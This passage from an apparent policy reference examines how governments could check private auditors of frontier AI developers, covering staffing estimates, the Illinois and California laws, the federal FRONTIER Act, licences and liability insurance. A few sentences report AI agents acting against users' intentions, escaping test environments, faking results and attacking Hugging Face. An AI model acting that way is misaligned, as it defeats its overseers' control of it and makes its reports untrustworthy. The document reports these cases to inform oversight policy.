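| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | On demand |
| Credit ratings of securities | 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
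| Radio devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | Limited |
| Company accounts | Under 30 | Under 30 | If there is suspicion |

Governments tend to have more staff relative to the size of the industry where a failure could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. A few companies also tend to dominate these industries. Stein and colleagues think frontier AI may well be one of them, and conclude that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of audit staff, many of them technical specialists.

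The paper describes its estimate as a first, simplistic one, and the scaling is fragile. The nuclear figure comes from 36 people and an estimated market of only about $540 million, so a small change in either would move the estimate by hundreds of staff. Revenue is also a poor guide to the number of audits. If AI revenue quadrupled while the number of frontier developers stayed the same, this method would produce an estimate of four times as many staff.

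The figure for company accounts is misleading for a government that plans to oversee private auditors. It counts two officials at the SEC, who handle the PCAOB's appointments and budget, but leaves out the PCAOB's own staff of about 800, who check the auditors. With them included, the same method gives about 140 people for AI.

The PCAOB also has roughly one staff member for every audit it examines in a year. At that ratio, checking ten frontier developers with two audits a year each would take only about 20 people. But an AI audit may be harder to check than a set of accounts, and 20 people could hardly cover biology, hacking, model testing and company security in any depth. The estimate also rises from 20 to 140 if the workload grows with the industry's revenue rather than its number of companies.

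Repeating tests would require more staff. Based on the ranges from Stein and colleagues, a state would need between 8 and 83 full-time staff to repeat one demanding test on each of ten models a year. A few dozen people could probably read every report and repeat a few tests, but repeating most of the work would take hundreds.

### What do the existing agencies have?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), assesses the safety of new AI models for the Commerce Department. It receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November. If each member of staff cost $300,000, including benefits and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 33 people, with nothing left for computing. If it were all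 spent on computing instead, it would cover 25 investigations like METR's.

CAISSI also lacks stable leadership. The government hired and fired a director within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute is now also acting director. CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Its work with developers has depended on their voluntary cooperation.

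Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. Some critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the move could bring CAISSI more attention and money. Both could happen. More money would improve the chance of finding a problem an auditor missed, but political interference could reduce the chance of acting on it.

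The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan would authorise much more money, at $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029. At $300,000 per person, each year's funding could pay for 200 staff and leave $40 million for computing and other expenses. The draft would also let the agency charge auditors and large developers fees to recover its costs, and spend those fees without a further vote in Congress. The agency could pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, which is high for a civil servant but well below what leading AI companies offer.

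The agency would probably have less than $100 million to spend on checking auditors. Congress would still have to appropriate the money after authorising it, and overseeing private auditors is only one of 27 duties that the draft lists for the agency, alongside tasks such as labelling AI-generated content and comparing American AI with foreign competitors'. The section that establishes and funds the agency would also expire three years after the law took effect. If a problem that an auditor missed typically takes four years to come to light, the auditor could reasonably expect that nobody would be there to punish the failure.

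The draft has not become law. Later in June, a House committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that would write the agency into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's. That is enough for a serious testing programme, but the institute has relied on agreements with developers for access to their models. Developers could respond to an unwelcome finding by offering less access next time, which is the same problem METR describes.

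The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, has much stronger legal powers. It can demand documents and evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so, and the European Commission can fine developers. The office can also draw on a scientific panel. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts to the panel in June 2026. The panel gives the office a wider range of expertise, but its members are outside advisers, not full-time inspectors, and checking an auditor's files is slow work that needs people every week.

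The three agencies were not set up mainly to oversee private auditors, so it would be unfair to say they have failed at it. To take on that job now, the British institute would need legal powers, the European office would need enough full-time testers to use the powers it has, and the American agency would need nearly everything the job requires.

### Why is the discovery rate hard to measure?

A government could build all this capacity and still not know whether it worked. To calculate its discovery rate, it would have to know the total number of misses. A government that discovers two misses a year may have found all of them, or only two out of 40.

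Serious incidents are too rare for a government to judge auditors by how many occur. Suppose ten developers operate for five years without one. Even if each developer had a 6% chance of a serious incident every year, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in those 50 developer-years. A government therefore couldn't tell from the record alone whether the auditing was excellent or the developers were moderately lucky.

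Smaller incidents are more common. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. A state could check how many of these problems an auditor had missed. However, people record more incidents when they look harder, so an increase could mean either that safety has got worse or that monitoring has improved. Small incidents may also have different causes from the disasters that audits are meant to prevent.

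Planting flaws in models is a better way to measure auditors' detection rates, and a state could plant omissions in audit files to measure how often its own reviewers notice them. Both methods need many cases. If an auditor finds six of ten planted flaws, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 88%. In the earlier example with a 60% risk of disaster, auditors had to catch about 42% of unsafe developers to deter the rest, so ten tests could not show whether this auditor was good enough. If the auditor finds 60 of 100 planted flaws, the plausible range narrows to about 50% to 70%.

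Random back-checks can directly estimate how many problems auditors miss. If a state repeats 20 of 100 favourable audits, chosen at random, and finds three missed problems, there are probably about 15 across all 100. The estimate will be too low if the back-checks also miss problems, which is likely when they use the auditor's methods. The New York Comptroller's review of hiring-software audits was a rough version of such a back-check.

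A government can also use two independent sources to estimate how many of the auditors' misses neither has found. Suppose government reviewers find eight misses, whistleblowers report five, and two appear on both lists. The reviewers have found two of the whistleblowers' five, or 40%. If they found the same share of all misses, there are about 20 in total, nine of which neither source has found. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The method underestimates the total if both sources tend to notice the same obvious cases, and with numbers this small the estimate is only rough.

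METR ran a related check on its own evidence by picking 100 random messages from the agents' message board and trying to trace each one to a transcript it had. From this, it concluded that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A government could ask auditors to do the same by drawing a random sample of a developer's activity and showing how much of it their evidence covers. This would measure how much of the activity an auditor saw, but not whether the auditor understood it.

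### Should the state audit developers itself?

A government that can repeat an auditor's tests could presumably run them itself, which raises the question of why it needs private auditors.

In simulations by Bova and colleagues, direct government inspection removed more unsafe conduct than private auditing but also led to overregulation. If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast and brings a 20% risk of disaster, two developers who both cut corners receive an average payoff of 60 each per round, compared with 49 each if both are safe. A government that slows them down therefore does harm by the model's baseline measure, which leaves out harm to the public.

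The simulation also assumes that government inspectors are as good as the best private auditors, which is generous. If they caught only 20% of unsafe developers, they would deter nobody in the example where deterrence requires catching at least 42%. The same government might still get good audits from private firms. If it discovered 20% of their misses, a revocable payment of just over five times the profit gap would make thorough work worthwhile for them. A government can therefore buy more detection from private auditors than it can supply itself, provided it can afford the payment and rarely punishes good auditors by mistake.

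Private firms can also hire faster and pay more than governments can, and they have a reason to invent cheaper tests if they compete for work. Stein and colleagues recommend that mostly private firms handle audits of a company's governance and security, and standard tests that need only black-box access. Auditors in other industries already know how to do much of this work, and leaks from most of it would not endanger the public. The government would accredit the auditors, set quality standards and punish failures.

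Stein and colleagues want public bodies to be directly involved in testing for the most dangerous capabilities when the tests need gray-box or white-box access. The results can amount to instructions for misuse, such as a reliable way to get help with a biological weapon, so fewer people should see them. The methods are also new and unstandardised, so it is hard to write a contract for a private auditor or judge its work. And because few companies can afford to train frontier models, the number of tests may be small enough for a public body to manage.

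These reasons are sensible, but the nine industries only weakly support them. Stein and colleagues studied who audits each industry and did not measure how well the audits work. Aviation, one of their main examples of heavy public involvement, is also the industry in which weak oversight contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Private auditors also save the state less work when there are few developers. A state that back-checks 5% of the audits of 1,000 factories avoids 95% of the work, while one that back-checks half the audits of ten AI developers avoids only half. The state also needs experts on biological weapons, hacking and model internals whether it tests two models or ten.

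Government testing also helps with checking auditors, because people who run tests themselves are better at spotting a weak test in someone else's report. If a government team finds a danger in a model that a private auditor has passed, it has found a possible miss without a separate back-check. The auditor and the government team also catch more unsafe developers together than either would alone. If the auditor catches 60% and the government team independently catches 40% of the rest, together they catch 76%, and a government team working alone would have to catch that share to do as well.

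Kalkar and colleagues, however, want the body that oversees auditors to stay out of testing. Their worry about conflicts of interest is reasonable, because an agency that had tested a model and found nothing wrong would be embarrassed to announce that the private auditor should have found a problem. Separate agencies for testing and for overseeing auditors would reduce the conflict, but both would need the same scarce experts. Relying on public testing alone is also risky because a government could suppress the results. It would matter less that CAISSI has stopped publishing if licensed private auditors were reporting on the same models.

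The right division of work between government and private auditors may also change. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in fields such as aviation and medical devices learned from years of direct access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually let private auditors do some of the work. A government could do the same with frontier AI, testing the most dangerous capabilities itself and handing over each kind of test once it knows what a good one looks like. This assumes that tests stay useful long enough to standardise, which is less certain for AI than for aircraft.

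## How do the audit laws of 2026 provide for checking auditors?

Illinois is the only US state that will make frontier developers hire independent auditors, but its law gives officials almost no way to check those auditors' work. California will approve and register auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. A federal bill would require audits, license the auditors of the largest developers and let the government order repeat audits, but Congress has not passed it.

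### Who has to hire an auditor?

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, signed in early July 2026, requires companies to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2028 if they train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and took in over $500 million the year before. Earlier laws in California and New York, and parts of the EU's AI Act, mainly require developers to assess their own risks and disclose what they do about them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

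Under the Illinois act, the auditor checks whether the developer has published a safety framework and substantially complied with it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. It must also describe the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but the developer chooses those thresholds, so an auditor could correctly pass a developer that followed a weak framework. If an auditor misses something it was required to check, it will mostly be a departure from the framework rather than a dangerous model.

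California's governor signed two laws on 9 September 2026. Under the first, SB 813 (CalMatters, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate expert auditors as IVOs. The second, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. Companies could already seek independent tests, as CIO Dive points out, so an IVO will mainly add the state's approval.

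Connecticut is trying the idea on a smaller scale. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) set up a pilot, due to start in July 2027, in which IVOs assess whether AI models meet standards based on best practice in preventing harm. The Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) then replaced it with a very similar pilot. According to a Connecticut General Assembly (2026) analysis, the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and a policy institute at the University of Connecticut will evaluate the results. Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for IVOs, describes the pilot as voluntary. The institute could learn a lot by having several IVOs examine the same system without seeing one another's conclusions.

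The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create two kinds of audit. Frontier developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI development and took in more than $50 million over three years would count as "large" and need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. Those that spent at least $10 billion and took in more than $5 billion over the same period would count as "very large" and also have to hire a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the developer's safety measures were good enough and report at least every six months. A lab that spent billions on a frontier model before it had anything to sell would not be audited under either the Illinois act or the federal bill.

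According to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft he and Trahan published in June.

The EU's AI Act does not require independent audits of general-purpose models, but it does require developers to evaluate the most capable ones. A voluntary 2025 code of practice sets out how. Companies that sign it also agree to have qualified outside evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is understandable in a young field, but it gives companies that do not want an outside evaluator little reason to search hard for one.

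The table compares the main measures. It leaves out Connecticut's pilot.

| Question | Illinois | California | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes, yearly from 2028 | No | Yes, with an extra assessment for the largest developers | Only for companies that sign, with exceptions |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor? | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer |
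| Who approves auditors? | Nobody | A state agency | The Commerce Department, for IVOs only | Nobody |
| Can officials order a repeat? | No such power in the act | No such power in either law | Yes, for IVO assessments | The EU AI Office can test the model itself |
| What can a mistaken auditor lose? | Nothing under the act | Its registration or IVO status | Its licence, if it is an IVO | Nothing under the code |
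| Who funds the oversight? | Developers, through fees | Auditors, through fees | Nobody, apart from fees for a register of developers | The European Commission |

### How do auditors qualify?

All of these measures let the developer choose its auditor. The Illinois act and both California laws forbid or discourage the most obvious conflicts of interest. In Illinois, for example, the developer and auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. These rules do not stop a developer from switching auditors the following year.

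Auditors need no licence under the Illinois act. They must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but the act does not say who decides whether they have it. In practice, the developer will decide first when it chooses an auditor, and the attorney general could dispute that choice in court.

Registering as an auditor under California's AB 1405 is easy. The auditor submits contact details, a description of its services in at most 500 words, any certifications it holds and its standard procedure, but does not have to pass a test. The law does require auditors to use competent staff, and bars them from assigning anyone who worked on the same subject for the client in the past 12 months.

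The final version of AB 1405 bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with a client only while they are working on that client's audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. Without that waiting period, a developer can reward an auditor for a favorable report by hiring them once the audit ends.

Becoming an IVO in California should be harder, but the agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. It must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers will know which tests are realistic, but they will also have an interest in auditors their employers find acceptable.

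The FRONTIER Act is much stricter with IVOs. An applicant would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions. But whoever carries out the yearly compliance audits would not need a licence.

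### What would officials see?

Illinois officials will normally see only a version of the audit report that the developer has redacted. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish this version and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that could endanger security, as long as it explains why. Even if officials ask for the report, the Illinois act entitles them only to a redacted copy.

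The act also exempts unredacted reports and auditors' working papers held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. But there may be few working papers to obtain, because developers can stop auditors from taking notes, making copies or removing documents. These restrictions help to prevent leaks, but they can also leave a reviewer with no auditor's file to check.

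California doesn't require the auditor to give its report to anyone but the developer. The auditor must keep the supporting evidence for ten years, and the agency can obtain information if someone reports a violation. Oversight therefore relies on complaints, as it does under New York's rules on hiring software. The developer is unlikely to complain about a lenient report, and the public may never see it. The most likely source of complaints is the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation if they report misconduct. IVOs must also report to the agency every year on their methods and funding, but not on their findings.

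Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, and the report would describe any limits on the IVO's access. The Under Secretary could demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it, which the IVO and the developer would have to keep for at least five years. These materials are enough to review an IVO's work properly. The rules on the simpler compliance audits are unclear. One provision gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report, while another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions.

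The bill is also the only American measure that provides for back-checks. Like the June draft, it would let officials order a second assessment to test earlier findings. The Under Secretary could require the developer to obtain one, or require "a licensed IVO" to prepare it. That wording seems to let the Under Secretary choose a different IVO from the first, although the bill does not make this clear or specify who would pay. It would be better to settle these points in advance, because if the developer chose the second auditor too, the second assessment could simply confirm the first one's mistake.

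None of the American measures requires the random reviews that Kalkar and colleagues proposed. Under the federal bill, the Under Secretary could repeat randomly chosen assessments, but would not have to repeat any.

Officials might also learn from accidents about problems that auditors missed, but they will learn of very few if only disasters have to be reported. In Illinois, a theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. The federal bill has no such condition for either. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face would probably have been reportable in Illinois only if it fitted a separate category for models that deceive their developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk.

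### Who pays for the oversight?

Illinois has a good source of money for oversight. Its emergency management agency must charge large frontier developers for the cost of administering the act, and the act sets no upper limit on the charge. If the agency hired 20 specialists at $300,000 each and split the cost equally among ten developers, each would pay $600,000 a year, a trivial amount for companies of this size. But the act doesn't require the agency to check auditors, so developers could object to paying for staff to do it.

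California instead charges auditors registration fees, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the system and which the agency can spend only once the legislature appropriates them. Auditors have much less money than developers. If 20 auditors had to pay for ten investigators at $300,000 a year each, the fee would be $150,000 a year, which might drive out the small non-profits that do some of the best work.

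The FRONTIER Act has the most demanding oversight and the least money for it. It contains no appropriation, its only fees cover the cost of keeping a register of developers, and it omits the funding that the June draft would have authorised. As written, it would require an official with no budget to judge the most technically difficult audits, though the separate bill to fund the federal AI agency could fill this gap.

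### What happens to an auditor whose report was wrong?

The Illinois act penalizes only developers, so an auditor that approved an unsafe developer would face no penalty under it, even if this were widely known. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, for violations such as failing to obtain an audit or breaking their own safety frameworks. The attorney general might argue that hiring an incompetent auditor breaks the law, but the developer would still pay the penalty.

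California can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, after giving it a chance to put things right. If the auditor is a licensed accounting firm, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. SB 813 requires the agency to write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's status. The agency must consider failures to follow standards, conflicts of interest, poor records and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. These grounds may or may not cover an honest report that turned out to be wrong.

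The federal bill is much stricter. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on finding that a model it verified fails, or has failed, to keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate solution, and that the developer failed to carry it out. Showing that no competent auditor could have found the problem is not a defence.

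This rule could discourage auditors from admitting mistakes. An IVO that learns that one of its earlier favourable findings is no longer valid must tell the government within seven days. If the problem was there all along, the bill, read literally, requires revocation of the IVO's licence even if the developer fixes the problem immediately, because the model had failed and the developer was not to blame. An IVO that kept quiet would be breaking the law, but would lose its licence only if someone found out. The rule would work better if auditors who promptly reported their own mistakes could keep their licences.

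It may also be hard to prove that an IVO missed something. The bill treats mitigation as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed method for this calculation, and two competent IVOs could reach opposite answers about the same model. An Under Secretary who wanted to spare an IVO could easily decline to find that it had missed anything.

An IVO would risk little beyond losing its licence. The bill forbids IVOs to knowingly misrepresent their findings but sets no fine for doing so. It also protects them from lawsuits over any catastrophe caused by a model they assessed, unless the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence that their wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Some protection is reasonable, because a single $1 billion claim would bankrupt any specialist auditor and few would accept the work at that risk. But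 lawsuits can expose bad audits, as they did in the PIP scandal.

### Can a licence replace a revocable payment?

None of these measures has the government pay auditors a reward that it can take back. A licence could serve the same purpose, because an auditor that loses its licence also loses the profit from all future audits. The following example is this reference's own, with illustrative figures.

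Suppose an IVO has four clients and charges each of them $1.5 million a year. A thorough audit costs it $1.2 million and a careless one $700,000. If it is always thorough, it makes $300,000 per client, or $1.2 million a year. If it expects to stay in business for another five years, its licence is worth $6 million, ignoring interest. Being careless with all four clients this year would save it $2 million. It will therefore be careless unless that carries more than a one-in-three chance of losing its licence.

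If all four clients turn out to be unsafe, the state has four misses to find, and it needs only about a 10% chance of discovering each one and revoking the licence. At that discovery rate, a revocable payment would have to exceed $5 million per developer to have the same effect, whereas the licence costs the government nothing. The licence is so effective because one discovered miss puts the auditor's income from every client at risk.

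The discovery rate needed depends heavily on the number of clients. With ten clients, about 4% would be enough, but with one client, or with four of which only one was unsafe, it would have to be 33%. An IVO for frontier developers would probably have few clients, most of them reasonably careful, so a rate of 10% may be too optimistic. For comparison, the rate for New York's agency was about 6%.

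If the government found 30% of misses but revoked the licence in only a quarter of those cases, the effective discovery rate would be 7.5%, and the IVO with four clients would do better by being careless. Mandatory revocation is meant to prevent officials from hesitating to revoke. But if there were only two or three IVOs, officials would be under heavy pressure to find an excuse not to revoke a licence.

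More IVOs would make each one easier to replace but also make a licence less valuable. If competition reduced the profit on a thorough audit from $300,000 to $50,000, the licence in the example would be worth only $1 million. The IVO could save $2 million by being careless, so it would choose to be careless even if it were certain to lose its licence. Fathom welcomes the FRONTIER Act as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers. Competition could improve the tests, but a government relying on licences has to make sure that thorough auditors still earn a healthy profit. The bill at least requires a yearly report to Congress on the number of IVOs, their independence and whether they can meet demand.

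Developers can also threaten an IVO's income, and their threat may be more believable than the state's. Suppose an IVO finds a serious problem, and reporting it creates a 50% chance that the client leaves. Losing the client would cost the IVO $1.5 million over five years, so reporting has an expected cost of $750,000. If the state discovers 10% of unreported problems and the IVO then loses its licence, worth $6 million, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $600,000. The IVO would therefore earn more by keeping quiet unless the state's discovery rate rose above 12.5%.

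The pressure would be worse if the finding could stop a product launch. Under the federal bill, an IVO that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend the model. That power helps protect the public, but it also gives a developer a strong reason to pay an auditor to stay silent, and the payment could far exceed the value of the auditor's licence.

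Strict revocation also penalizes good auditors. Suppose each of the four clients has a 10% chance of being unsafe in any year, and a thorough IVO catches 60% of unsafe developers. If the state discovers a quarter of the misses, the IVO has an 18% chance of losing its licence within five years. If the state discovers all of them, the chance is 56%. A government with enough expertise would therefore be wise to judge whether the IVO's work was reasonable, instead of punishing every miss.

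Illinois does not license auditors, so it cannot punish them by revoking a licence. Concern for their reputation could partly replace that threat if developers wanted respected auditors, but a developer that wants an easy audit will prefer an auditor known for leniency.

### Are audits worth having if nobody checks them?

Supporters of these laws argue that someone has to start. The Illinois sponsor, quoted in Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, wants safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that delaying the audits until 2028 gives people about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Requiring audits should also help, because few firms will train auditors if developers don't have to hire them.

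Some industry groups object to compulsory audits, according to FMG's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill*. Another common complaint is that rules differ between states. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois act as part of a growing patchwork.

A more serious worry is that the audits will give false reassurance. Illinois will have much the same arrangement as the old system in Gujarat, which produced many false reports, except that Illinois won't require auditors to be certified, as Gujarat did. But AI evaluators probably care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, and Illinois will publish redacted versions of the reports. Outsiders could then point out weak audits, as Holznagel did with Facebook's, if the redacted reports contain enough detail.

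California's legislators also had to decide how much legal protection an audit should give a developer. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers a defence against lawsuits if an approved body had certified their AI. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case. This gives developers less reason to hire an IVO, but a bad audit also does less harm to victims. The caution seems right, because no system for checking IVOs is in place yet.

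### Could federal law override the states?

The Illinois and California laws still stand as of December 2026, but their main provisions have not taken effect. Most of the Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, says it also takes effect in January 2027.

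The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to two House committees on 23 July as the latest step. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

The federal bill aims partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits, transparency or incident reports on catastrophic risk. This would probably override the Illinois audits, although the meaning of "new" could be disputed. California's two laws might survive because they place duties on auditors and the state agency, not on developers.

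The Illinois agency can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit requirements, and developers can then comply with the state act by following the federal law.

Replacing the Illinois audits with the full federal system would greatly improve the checking of the largest developers' auditors. But those developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one able to take a client. If Congress passed the bill without providing staff to review applications, that requirement might never take effect, and the largest developers would have only the unlicensed compliance auditors that Illinois already requires.

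## Can an audit scheme be designed to need less checking by the state?

A government with few inspectors could stop developers from choosing their own auditors, have insurers or courts do some of the checking, or encourage other people to report what auditors missed. Each of these measures could save public money, but some would save much less than their supporters hope.

### Central assignment and pooled payment

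Under central assignment, developers pay into a common fund and someone else chooses their auditors. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, reviewed research on audits in many industries and suggested that a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditors for AI. Besides the Gujarat experiment, they cite evidence that car owners pick lenient inspectors when they can choose their own. They also cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, in which auditors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before.

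Central assignment makes auditors more honest but not more diligent. In the earlier example of an IVO with four clients, the state had to discover more than 12.5% of unreported problems to keep the IVO honest. If clients can't leave, a much smaller percentage is enough, unless the developer offers a bribe. But to make careless audits unprofitable, the state still has to discover about 10% of the problems the IVO misses, even if all four clients are unsafe.

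Drawing auditors' names at random is easy, and it stops officials from sending a weak auditor to a favoured developer. Deciding which firms are good enough to go on the list is harder, and in AI the list may be very short. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators tend to specialise. Apollo Research, which had only about 15 to 20 staff when they wrote, mainly tests for deception, and SecureBio mainly tests for biological risks. A lottery for biological testing might therefore have only one entrant.

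An administrator could instead draw each developer's audit team from several organisations and replace some of its members every year. Replacing all of them would waste knowledge, because auditors take time to learn how a client works. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on compulsory rotation for this reason.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many, and acknowledges that competition suits voluntary checks better than compulsory ones. With a single IVO, the state would not need to assign IVOs to developers, but it could hardly threaten to replace the only one.

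### An oversight board with its own funding

Raji and colleagues also propose an audit oversight board for AI, modelled on the PCAOB. It could be part of a public agency or stand alone. The board would set the scope and standards of audits, discipline auditors, and decide whether they may sell other services to the companies they audit. Auditors who hope to sell other services have a reason to please the client. Raji and colleagues cite a study that found emissions-testing garages with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits.

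In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue for a board mainly because written standards for AI go out of date quickly. In less than a year, OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT and added the ability to work with images, so a standard for the original version would have missed much of what the new one could do. The board would keep revising the standards. It would also have auditors examine how a company develops its models and whether its staff take safety seriously, as well as the finished product.

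Better standards would make auditors easier to check. A reviewer can much more easily show that an auditor skipped a required test than that it used poor judgement. A single board could also set a minimum level of competence. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that without such a board, rival organisations may compete to certify auditors more cheaply and quickly, at the expense of quality.

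A levy on developers would free the board from yearly votes on its budget. Brundage and colleagues would go further and give it several sources of money. They would also let several governments appoint and remove its members, so that no single government could capture it. This looks sensible after the recent replacement of almost the whole PCAOB board, although governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on its members.

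An oversight board would still need specialists to read reports and repeat tests, so creating one would change who employs them more than how many are needed. The board would also need the state to give it legal powers and enforce its decisions. *Auditing of AI* (2024) similarly concludes from workplace safety that "no audit is stronger than the institutions backing it".

### Mandatory liability insurance

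The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making developers buy liability insurance. Unlike an IVO, an insurer that underestimates a developer's risks has to pay for the resulting harm out of its own capital. It would therefore want a thorough audit and have its own reason to check any auditor it hired.

Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a cursory one and reduces the yearly chance of a very large claim from 2% to 1%. An insurer that would have to pay $300 million saves an average of $3 million a year in claims, so it buys the thorough audit. An insurer that would have to pay only $50 million saves an average of $500,000, so it doesn't. This incentive works even if the state never discovers the problems that audits miss.

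These are realistic amounts of cover. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think-tank report that Fathom sponsored, cites reporting that OpenAI has up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. Specialist AI insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

But the worst losses could be far larger than any insurer can pay. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion. If the thorough audit halved a 2% chance of a loss that size, it would be worth $100 million a year to society but still only $3 million to an insurer whose cover stopped at $300 million. The insurer would refuse to pay an extra $5 million for the audit, even though the public would gain 20 times that amount.

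Insurers also rely on claims arriving separately, but a fault in one widely used model could cause thousands of claims at once. CSIS reports that more than 60 US insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their policies, and that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. If insurance became compulsory but no insurer would sell it, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to arrange cover.

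Another objection is that insurers have few past claims on which to base prices. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that this is true of every new risk, and that AI systems are fairly cheap to test. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, gives the example of nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers expected about one serious incident in every 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report from that time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

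The nuclear example is impressive, but reactors change slowly, and Trout accepts that the speed of change in AI is a real problem. Cyber insurance is a closer comparison but less encouraging. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout thinks these insurers have recently improved, because they now scan customers' systems continuously and insist on measures such as multi-factor authentication.

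Harms that nobody can trace to a developer may be the hardest to insure against. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned California's advisers that insurance probably won't work without liability. If criminals used several AI models to plan an attack, the victims might never learn which model gave the crucial help, so no developer's insurer would have to pay. Developers also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard terms cap what it owes a business customer at 12 months of fees, with an exception for some intellectual property claims.

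Insurers can even make misses harder to discover. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company, because the findings could have been used as evidence of negligence. Trout recommends transparency rules and "no-fault" liability, under which a developer pays for certain catastrophes whether or not it was careless. That would give developers and insurers less reason to hide evidence of negligence, although victims would still have to show whose model caused the harm.

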